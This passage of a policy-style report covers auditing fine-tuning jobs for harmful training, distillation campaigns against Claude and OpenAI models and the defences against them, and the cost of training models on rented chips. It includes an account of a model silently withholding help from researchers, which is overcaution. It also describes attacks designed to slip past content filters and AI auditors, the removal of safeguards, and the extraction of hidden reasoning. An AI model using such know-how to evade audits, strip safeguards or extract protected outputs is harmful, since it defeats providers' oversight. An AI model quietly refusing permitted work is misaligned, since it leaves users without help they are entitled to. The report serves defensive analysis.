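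Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4 with a set of tools. It could read the training examples, have another model summarise the whole dataset, and test the model on the same questions before and after tuning. It could also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, or a version of that test adapted to what it had found in the data. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted every score above a chosen threshold as an alarm.

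They tested the auditor on eight attacks from earlier research and five harmless jobs, all run on OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The auditor examined every job 20 times with each set of tools, for 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs per set, and more than 1,400 audits in total. The attacks were designed to be hard to spot. OpenAI's content filter flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets, and in another, where 1% of the examples were malicious, it flagged only ordinary ones.

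With all its tools, the auditor detected attacks in 90 of the 160 audits (56.2%), at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It detected each of the eight attacks at least once.

| What the auditor could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
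| Data, questions and adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, adapted test and summary | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

A provider that sees only the finished model is at a serious disadvantage, because the auditor needed the training data to know what to look for. A platform like Tinker receives that data in batches, so it would first have to piece the dataset together. It would also struggle to audit a job before training, because some of the data would not have arrived yet.

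The unusually low 4.2% in the table shows how fragile the results are at a 1% false-alarm rate. With only 100 audits of harmless jobs, two or three very high scores can raise the threshold enough to eliminate most detections. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the last three sets of tools performed almost identically.

The false-alarm rate is just as uncertain. One alarm in 100 independent audits would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, and the uncertainty here is greater because the audits covered the same five jobs 20 times each. Egler and colleagues also chose some difficult harmless jobs, such as training on Kashmiri text and on insecure code written for teaching, so a provider with more ordinary customers might see fewer false alarms.

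Some of the false alarms were partly justified. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. A provider may want to know about such damage even when the customer did not intend it.

The study is more than a year old. A newer model would probably be a better auditor, though attackers can improve too. The researchers tried and failed to distract the auditor with misleading training data, but they think a more sophisticated adversary might succeed. They do not consider the system ready for commercial use.

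### Ten harmful jobs among ten thousand

Even a 1% false-alarm rate causes trouble when almost all customers are honest. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and ten of them are harmful. With the auditor's best result:

- harmful jobs caught: 10 × 0.562 ≈ 6
- harmful jobs missed: about 4
- innocent jobs flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only about one in 19 flagged jobs would be harmful. The figure of ten harmful jobs is invented, because nobody outside the providers knows how many they receive, but the proportions would be similar for any rare kind of misuse. If the actual false-alarm rate were 5%, the auditor would still catch about six harmful jobs but would flag 500 innocent ones.

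Catching more of the harmful jobs would barely change this. An auditor that caught all ten would still flag 100 harmless ones, so only one alarm in 11 would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help far more, because about six of every 16 alarms would then be correct.

Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of each fine-tuning job and gave the results to another agent, which investigated further and reached a verdict. When it could only inspect the training data and question the models, this system detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, whereas a single auditor with the same tools detected 5.6%. The system would need testing on many more harmless jobs before a provider could count on a false-alarm rate near zero.

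Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. A single audit with those tools cost about $1, and the researchers' fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average. Running eleven agents per job would probably cost more than $11, or around a tenth of the price of the training. Human review would cost more. If a specialist needed half a day for each of the 106 flagged jobs in the example, one person could check them all in about ten weeks. A company that has just sold 10,000 jobs for $1.2 million can afford that, so it can reasonably have a person review each flagged job instead of rejecting them all automatically, which would turn away 100 honest customers to stop six dishonest ones.

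### What identity checks, delay and monitoring add

An auditor that misses 44% of attacks is much weaker if a rejected customer can come back under another name. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, the chance that at least one of three attempts would get through is

1 − 0.562³ ≈ 82%

The attempts would not be independent, since the auditor caught some attacks much more easily than others. But the calculation still shows why a provider needs to know who its customers are. If the provider has verified a customer's identity, one alarm can lead it to look more closely at everything else that customer has done, and a ban is harder to evade.

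Knowing who its customers are can also help a provider reduce false alarms. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 jobs come from long-standing customers whose business the provider understands, and that all ten harmful jobs are among the other 1,000. If the provider audits only those 1,000, it still catches about six harmful jobs but flags only ten harmless ones. However, it would miss harmful jobs from a trusted customer that is dishonest or whose account has been stolen. Microsoft similarly uses invitations to limit who can submit jobs for GPT-5.

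Delaying the release of a tuned model gives the provider time to test it. OpenAI seems to do this already. In May 2026, a user complained on its forum that jobs were failing because of internal errors in an automatic check called "refusals_v3". Such a check resembles the standard test of harmful requests, which on its own caught fewer than a fifth of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The delay can be short, because a simple audit of the kind Egler and colleagues ran takes several minutes.

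Monitoring a tuned closed model in use can catch attacks that an audit misses. The provider sees what the customer asks for and what the model answers, so it no longer has to guess the purpose from the training data. It can also stop a harmful answer or switch the model off. Egler and colleagues did not include monitoring in their experiment but thought it might improve the results. A provider that audits each job and then monitors the model has two chances to notice an attack, but they are not independent, because a customer who has disguised the training may also disguise the requests.

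### After the download

All of this protection depends on the model staying on the provider's servers. Tinker's customers can export what they train, either as a complete model or as a small add-on for the original model, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints*. They can run the exported copy on their own hardware or publish it. Thinking Machines Lab no longer sees the requests sent to that copy or its answers, and closing the customer's account doesn't disable it.

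The timing of an audit matters more on a platform like Tinker, which lets customers export weights, than on a closed service. A closed service that discovers an attack a month late can still shut the model down, but Tinker has to discover it before the customer exports the weights. The company's terms give most departing customers 30 days to download their work, except those it expels for breaking the rules. This right does not cover weights the company has not agreed to release, such as those of Inkling 2 Small during its first week.

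Once a model's weights have been downloaded, its provider has to rely on written rules. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids anyone who downloads the company's own weights from removing safeguards for prohibited purposes, such as weapons or malicious code. The company can act only if it learns of a violation, and someone running the model privately is unlikely to report one.

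A platform could audit every job and refuse to export anything suspicious, but if the model is open-weight, the customer can download the original weights and do the training elsewhere, for instance on rented chips. A refusal is then mainly an inconvenience. The criminal group could set up the training itself and would lose only some time, while the lone novice might have to give up or wait for someone else to publish a model with its safeguards already removed.

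## Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one

A fine-tuning service or a rented chip can do the training, but someone still has to supply the examples. Distillation is appealing because a stronger model can produce thousands of good examples in hours, while writing them by hand is slow and expensive. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model being trained the student.

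### From questions to a trained student

The actor first collects questions, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems, then sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It usually throws out bad answers, for instance programs that don't run, and then trains the student on the rest with supervised fine-tuning. The actor doesn't need the teacher's weights for any of these steps.

Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents to see how laboratories train models on the outputs of stronger ones. In one case, according to Clubic's account of the investigation, *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.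 A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this is worthwhile because a laboratory buys an answer to a hard problem once and can then train on it as often as it likes.

A teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning or write new tasks for the student. A laboratory that owns the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token it chose. Outside customers normally get only the teacher's text, not these probabilities.

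### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

If the answer to a hard mathematics problem is a single number, the student model has only one or two tokens to learn from and may memorise them. A full solution might run to 2,000 tokens, and each step is closer to something the student can already do. It also contains examples of splitting up a problem, choosing a tool and correcting a mistake. This is why the leading American developers hide most of their models' reasoning and give customers a summary.

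OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal test of how much a student model gains from the teacher's hidden reasoning. All the students started from the same pretrained model. Some learned only from what a customer normally sees: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's tool use. Others also learned from the exact reasoning. The training data covered programming and defensive security work, and OpenAI wanted to know how much hacking ability the students would gain from it. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that the students with the exact reasoning did better.

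A student model can learn a great deal without seeing its teacher's full reasoning. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained small Qwen models on long tasks by having them copy a teacher's actions, with or without short summaries of its reasoning. They measured success on AppWorld, which tests whether a model can complete everyday tasks by operating simulated apps.

| Student | Teacher | What the student learned from | Before | After |
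|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions only | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions only | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions and summaries | 7% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | Visible outputs and summaries | 7% | 48% |

Training on the closed teacher's outputs also raised the smaller student's score from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, the public set of software bugs. These students have at most 32 billion weights and started from very low scores, so they had a lot of room to improve. A model already close to the frontier would probably gain less.

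### What distillation cannot pass on

Distillation replaces some of the data and research used in post-training, but a laboratory that wants a model of Kimi K3's size still has to pretrain 2.8 trillion weights or start from a model that someone else pretrained. Clubic also notes that a student model acquires only some of its teacher's abilities.

Most of the teacher's safeguards do not transfer to the student, and those that run on the server never do. The student could learn the teacher's refusals if the training examples included them, but an actor who wants a useful model will probably leave them out.

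Keeping dangerous subjects out of the teacher's answers may not help much either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the company's own research in which distillation helped a model reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the examples contained little about those subjects. The report gives no figures for this. The finding is plausible for hacking, which depends heavily on general skill at planning and programming. In biology, a student that reasons better can make better use of the facts it learned in pretraining, but distillation on unrelated subjects would not teach it facts that its developer had filtered out.

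### Permitted and forbidden uses

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Laboratories routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Others train on the outputs of open-weight models, whose developers often allow it. The American developer Thinking Machines Lab, for example, trained Inkling partly on data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

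OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Anthropic also does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so a Chinese laboratory that trains on Claude's answers breaks two of the company's rules. Anthropic also alleges fraud and stolen credentials. Clubic rightly separates those allegations from the training technique, which is not illegal in itself.

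The boundary between acceptable and unauthorised distillation is hard to draw in practice, and Fortune (2026) noted that the accused companies' conduct was close to standard industry practice. A company that buys 5,000 answers for a research paper and one that collects millions for a commercial rival are doing the same thing on different scales. American law offers providers limited help. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, reported in June that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

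### Anthropic's accusations

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, an interested party that sells the models in question and competes with the companies it accuses. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) points out that it has also consistently favoured export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies with "high confidence", but outsiders cannot check the account records and other technical evidence it relies on.

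The first report, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to the Chinese developer MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests that nearly all the delay in copying a new model this way comes from collecting its answers and training on them.

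The September figures are more than ten times as large. Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges in five campaigns.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
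| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are a poor guide to which company was most active, because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, for example, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The totals also don't measure the number of training examples, since most of Zhipu's exchanges tidied up answers it had already collected.

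Anthropic had given a much lower figure for Alibaba in June, when it attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to the company in a letter to two senators (Kundu, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). If both counts are right and cover the same activity, Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July. That is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after sending the letter.

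According to the September report, Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. Zhipu focused on hacking ability before it released GLM-5.3, mostly by collecting answers from another American laboratory's best model and having Claude grade them. This is Anthropic's most specific claim about a dangerous ability in a downloadable model, because GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic does not estimate how much weaker GLM-5.3 would have been without those answers.

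Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returning its answers as their own and keeping them for training. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days. If true, this breached customers' privacy and could also distort measurements of the lag, because a benchmark run through Moonshot's own service might partly have measured Claude. Tests on downloaded weights, such as CAISI's of GLM-5.2, avoid this problem.

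### Denials and other accusers

Moonshot denied in July that it had used distillation to make Kimi K3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's October account of GLM-5.3. Chinese representatives called distillation an ordinary development technique at a July meeting with American officials in Chengdu and said they were willing to act on proven theft, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, another account of the Reuters investigation.

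OpenAI has since described a campaign against its own models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests aimed at extracting hidden reasoning, mostly on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the effort, but it was not sure that a single actor was behind all of it. It also said that the requests had not necessarily succeeded. The number is far smaller than Anthropic's, but OpenAI counted only requests that fitted one pattern of extraction, while Anthropic counted all the exchanges it attributed to a campaign.

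Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier accused DeepSeek of "inappropriately" distilling OpenAI's models to train R1. In a February 2026 report, Google documented a campaign of 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. Both companies share Anthropic's commercial interest, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources would be.

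Tom's Hardware reports that in early July, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The same attacks stopped working after the researchers told the companies. The hidden reasoning could therefore be extracted during the months in question, though this doesn't establish who took it or how much they got.

### How much of the progress comes from distillation

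Anthropic argued in February that Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The American government takes a similar view, according to Mediafax, while people in the Chinese industry also credit better algorithms and model designs. The two positions are compatible because neither side has quantified its claim.

Answers harvested from a stronger model could supply most of a laboratory's post-training data but hardly any of its pretraining data. If the exchanges in Anthropic's September report averaged 1,000 tokens each (an assumption, since Anthropic gives no average), they would contain 190 billion tokens. That is 1,900 times the size of a large fine-tuning dataset (100 million tokens), but only about 0.4% of the 45 trillion tokens on which Thinking Machines Lab pretrained Inkling. Recent improvements have come increasingly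 from post-training, so the harvested data could matter a great deal. Anthropic says it found significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

None of this measures the effect on a real model. The experiments by OpenAI and by Kopiczko and colleagues show that distillation works, which nobody disputes, and OpenAI compared two kinds of distillation with each other, not with training without distillation. A laboratory that could not use Claude's answers could instead generate data with its own models or other open-weight ones, and use reinforcement learning wherever software can check the result. The effect of losing Claude's answers depends on how much worse those substitutes are.

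The lag is weak evidence for either side, because a laboratory that copies frontier models will trail them by some months, and so will one that does its own research with fewer chips.

A controlled experiment could answer much of this. Researchers would post-train several copies of one large pretrained model, each with the same computing budget. One copy would learn from a closed model's answers, another from those of open-weight models, and a third only from its own attempts and automatic checks. The researchers would compare the copies' scores on private tests and could convert the difference into months with the method used to measure the lag. The base model would need to be close to the frontier in size, since results from a student with 4 billion weights may not apply to larger models. Its pretraining data should also contain as little closed-model output as possible, which is hard to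 ensure now that the web contains so much AI-written text.

Even this would measure only how much distillation can add. To find out how much it added to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, researchers would need Moonshot's and Z.ai's training records, or the ability to retrain those models without the disputed data.

The new defences of autumn 2026 provide a rough natural experiment. If distillation drives much of the progress of Chinese models and the defences work, those trained after October should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released on 4 November, too early to test this. Laboratories can also keep using the answers they have already saved, which will delay any effect. The United States is also tightening access to chips, so a wider gap in 2027 would have at least two possible causes.

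### The defences of October 2026

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had cut the amount of data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99%. The defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning.

A conversation carries Claude's reasoning in encrypted form so that the model can continue its work. Anthropic now restricts which accounts and models can use that reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that sent the original request can use it, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Customers who opened accounts on or after 31 August also have less freedom to change earlier parts of a conversation when they use Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

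Anthropic also screens requests with a two-stage classifier, a pair of models trained to recognise attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic has explained this design for its filters against other kinds of misuse. A cheap first stage checks everything, and a slower, more accurate second stage checks only what the first one flags. The first stage can afford many false alarms because it doesn't block anything itself. For example, if it flagged 2% of innocent requests and the second stage wrongly confirmed 5% of those, the combined false-alarm rate would be

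0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%

Anthropic puts the actual rate below 0.1%. It also claims the safeguards are about as robust as those that keep Claude from helping with biological weapons (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*).

Finally, Anthropic acts against whole networks of accounts. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began. It caps usage by persistent offenders, and since 24 September it has charged for some requests it blocks, which makes repeated attempts expensive. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue.

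The claimed fall of 90 to 99% is in the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract. Anthropic measured it on its own platform, so the figure would not show extraction that Anthropic fails to notice or a distiller's move to another provider. The remaining data could still be useful. Cutting Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 99% would leave 1.5 million, and a thousand good examples have sometimes been enough.

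Distillers switch to other models when one is better defended. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable because of its stronger safeguards against hacking and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another laboratory's best model. Defending one model therefore protects an ability from being copied only to the extent that other providers with similar models have comparable defences.

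OpenAI has taken similar steps. In an automated test, attackers who adapted to the defences had an average success rate at recovering protected reasoning of 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. At those rates, the 16,000 requests in the July campaign would have yielded about 8,600 pieces of reasoning from the first model and 32 from the second.

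These measures do little to protect the visible outputs, which a provider cannot hide without making its product useless. The small student that rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld learned only from what GPT-5.6 Luna shows its customers. Providers could shorten their summaries, but a distiller would still have the teacher's actions. To stop that kind of distillation, a provider has to identify the customer or notice the volume of requests. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic can now require suspicious accounts to verify their identity, and that the company acknowledges it doesn't know how long its defences will hold against new techniques.

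### What the defences cost other users

An AI agent can send thousands of requests a day. If a false-alarm rate of 0.1% applies to each request, a developer whose software sends 5,000 a day could see up to five wrongly blocked, and might have to pay for them. Some developers have also had to rewrite software that edits earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic offers them a temporary setting that drops the affected reasoning instead, but warns that this can significantly increase output tokens, which customers pay for.

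O'Shei also objects that hidden reasoning makes agents harder to monitor. People who run agents read the reasoning to find out when one has stopped following instructions, often before it does any damage, and a summary may leave out the warning sign. O'Shei concedes that chain-of-thought text is not always a reliable account of what a model is doing, but customers who lose it have less evidence to judge by.

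AI researchers met a related problem in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters covering hacking, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier language models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use the model to speed up their own work. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* criticises the filter on model development because it could also catch safety research, which is hard to separate from model development, and because Fable 5 withheld help without telling the user. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Anthropic admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The distillation filter had told users from the start when it switched them to an Opus model, so a researcher flagged by mistake at least knew why the answers had got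 worse.

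## What rented chips can train

Fine-tuning and distillation start from an existing model. An actor who rents enough chips can also pretrain a new model, without inheriting another developer's filters, refusals or licence. Two formulas show how large a training run a given budget pays for.

### The two formulas

The first formula gives the amount of computation a run needs:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

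Active parameters are the weights a model uses to process each token. Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model, has 41 billion active parameters out of 975 billion in total. Training tokens are all the tokens a model processes during training, including repeats.

About two of the six operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition, run the model on a token. The other four then calculate how to adjust the weights.

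Inkling was trained on 45 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Training on that many tokens comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would have taken 24 times as much compute if the model used all its weights for every token.

The second formula gives the computation that a group of chips can supply:

compute delivered = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

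Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second in a given number format. For Nvidia's H100 it is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ in the 16-bit format and twice that in 8-bit. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the training program achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Time is in seconds.

If 750 H100 chips, roughly the threshold in a US rule on rented compute, run at 40% utilisation, they deliver about 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), that comes to 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of what Inkling needed.

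A smaller company's model would fit within those 90 days. Arcee AI, which has 30 employees, released Trinity Large Thinking on 1 April 2026. AI Beat (2026) reports that the model has about 398 billion weights, 13 billion of them active, and that Arcee trained the base model from scratch on 17 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Arcee used 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, but the 750 H100s could have done the same computation in about 52 days.

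| Training compute (FLOP) | Comparable run | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Trinity Large | 52 days |
| 2.3 × 10²⁴ | | 90 days |
| 10²⁵ | | 13 months |
| 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Inkling | 14 months |
| 10²⁶ | | Almost 11 years |

### What the chips cost

Running 750 chips for 90 days takes 1.62 million chip-hours, and the cost depends on which price the buyer can get. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for mid-October, one from completed rentals and one from advertised rates. The highest current price below is Amazon's rate for prepaid blocks of time, from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). The 2023 price comes from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

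| Price of an H100 | Per chip-hour | 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $4.4 million |
| Median advertised rate, October 2026 | $3.53 | $5.7 million |
| Amazon, prepaid | $5.97 | $9.7 million |
| Market index, second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $10.7 million |

The long fall in prices has since stopped. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In mid-October 2026, completed rentals still cost 4.6% more than a month earlier.

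At $2.74 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a dollar buys about 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The criminal group's $1 million would buy 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the compute used to train Trinity Large. Inkling's pretraining would cost about $21 million, which only the laboratory could afford.

The lone novice's $1,000 buys 5.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is far too little to train a useful general-purpose language model, but some specialised models need less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* puts the training compute of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $200 at current prices. Pilz, Heim and Brown mention AlphaFold because biological models could be dangerous without using much compute. The $200 does not cover the biological data or the knowledge needed to design such a model, and the novice has neither.

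### The distance to the frontier

Developers of closed models rarely publish how much compute they use, so figures for the 2026 frontier are estimates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest known models of December 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4, used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest training runs over the internet. The largest internet run used around 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies up to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the frontier. Epoch also found that frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. If that continued, the largest runs reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026.

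A second estimate in the same article also gives 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch calculated that a one-gigawatt data centre could train a model with that much compute, and considered it enough for a frontier run at the time. The 90-day run on 750 chips supplies less than a thousandth of that, and the same chips would need about 320 years to supply all of it. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the rent would be $5.8 billion, so even the laboratory, with its hundreds of millions, could not afford to rent enough compute for a frontier run. Either compute estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the conclusion would still hold.

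Compute is only a rough guide to capability, but Inkling shows what a model trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP could do in the summer of 2026. Thinking Machines Lab reports that it scored 97.1% on AIME 2026, a school mathematics competition, compared with 99.9% for Claude Fable 5. Inkling was much further behind on harder tests, scoring 54.3% against 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, and 29.7% against 53.3% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam. It was also trained partly on data generated by other open models, so its own 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP excludes some of the computation behind those scores.

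### What the price leaves out

The formula counts one successful pretraining run. It leaves out post-training, for example. Raschka reports that Inkling's reinforcement learning used more than 30 million rollouts, which are the model's attempts at tasks. Each token of an attempt takes about two operations per active weight to generate and six more if the model then trains on it. If the attempts averaged 10,000 tokens (an assumption), the total would be

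8 × 41 billion × 30 million × 10,000 ≈ 1 × 10²³ FLOP

or about 1% of pretraining. With attempts ten times as long, it would be 9%. The share of the rental bill would be larger, because generating text depends on how fast the chips can read their memory and uses their computing power poorly.

Failed runs and experiments can cost far more than the final training run. A developer has to test designs, data mixtures and settings on smaller models before a large run, and a fault partway through can waste days of rent. DeepSeek spent over $500 million on hardware, compared with $5.6 million for V3's final run, but that hardware also served other models and paying customers, so the comparison exaggerates the cost of experiments for one model. Still, a budget that covers only one run leaves no money for experiments or a second attempt.

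Utilisation also depends on the actor's skill. Pilz and colleagues note that bottlenecks become harder to avoid as developers divide training among more chips. If an inexperienced team reached 20% utilisation instead of 40%, the 90-day run would take 180 days and cost $8.9 million at the lowest current price.

Part of the difficulty is that the chips must keep their copies of the weights in step. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that they analyse a batch of data, make a small improvement to the weights and pass the change on to the others, several times a second. This requires much faster links than inference does, and chips with such links can cost more. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents computing power, said in December 2026 that prices were rising for large groups of chips with high-quality networks but falling for groups of fewer than about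 5,000 where network speed mattered little, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. A buyer of 750 chips for training fits neither description, because they want a small group with a fast network. Musk is also a large customer in the market he was describing.

Training also requires data and staff. Seventeen trillion tokens are too many to write or check by hand. Thinking Machines Lab combined public material with data acquired from others and data generated by models, then removed duplicates and low-quality text. This work takes skilled people, who may cost more than the chips. If each of Arcee's 30 employees cost $300,000 a year, which is a guess, the payroll would be $9 million a year, about twice the rent for the 90-day run.

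### Starting from released weights instead

An actor who downloads Inkling gets the result of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for nothing and can spend the whole budget on whatever the model lacks. The first formula, turned round, gives the number of tokens that the 90-day run could add:

2.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 41 billion) ≈ 9.4 trillion tokens

That is about a fifth of Inkling's original training data, and few actors have a use for that much. A more realistic project might continue training on 100 billion tokens (roughly a million books) about one field.

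| Starting point | Additional training | Chip-hours | Rent at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 trillion tokens, to reproduce Inkling's pretraining | 7.8 million | $21 million |
| Inkling | 100 billion tokens | 17,000 | $47,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 100 billion tokens | 43,000 | $120,000 |

The 750 chips could finish the Inkling job in about a day. However, adjusting every weight takes so much memory that, at 16 bytes per weight and 80 GB per chip, Inkling needs at least 195 H100s and Kimi K3 at least 560. These costs are also based on the same 40% utilisation, which would be a good result for a newcomer training a model of this size.

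The criminal group could therefore afford to continue training Kimi K3, though it could not afford to pretrain a much weaker model. The extra training would change the model's knowledge of one field. Even training on the full 9.4 trillion tokens would raise the total compute used to train Inkling by only 21%, too little for a large general improvement. Training on a single subject can also make a model worse at others unless the trainer mixes in general text.

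Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that leading developers can let others past the compute barrier by releasing weights. For an actor with a few million dollars, pretraining makes sense mainly if no released model will do. The data may have an unusual form, as in biology, or the actor may want to avoid any flaws hidden in someone else's weights.

### Better algorithms and the spread of capability

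The compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. If it halves every T months, the amount needed after t months is

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/T)

Ho and colleagues, whom Kembery cites, estimate T at 8.4 months for language models, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. This estimate is widely used, and RAND's figure of about eight months is nearly the same.

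*Kimi K3 marks a big shift in AI development* reports a more recent comparison from Moonshot, which says that two architectural changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. K2 had come out about a year earlier, so at that rate the compute needed halves about every nine months. This is the developer's figure for its own product, but it doesn't suggest that progress has slowed.

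Pilz and colleagues split the effect of money on performance into two steps. Hardware price performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations produce. Both improve over time, so a given model gets cheaper (the access effect) and a given budget buys a better model (the performance effect).

The table shows how long an actor limited to the compute of the 90-day run on 750 chips would have to wait to match Inkling, and how long to match a frontier model trained with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It applies the access effect, counting only gains from better algorithms.

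| Halving time | Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait to match Inkling | Wait to match the 2026 frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 months | 4.8-fold | 1 year | 4.6 years |
| 8.4 months | 2.7-fold | 1.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 13 months | 1.9-fold | 2.4 years | 11 years |

Open-weight models reach a given frontier level within months, so downloading one provides that capability several years sooner than waiting for pretraining to become cheap. The waits in the last column are also less certain than they look, because they assume that a trend measured over about a decade will continue for up to another decade.

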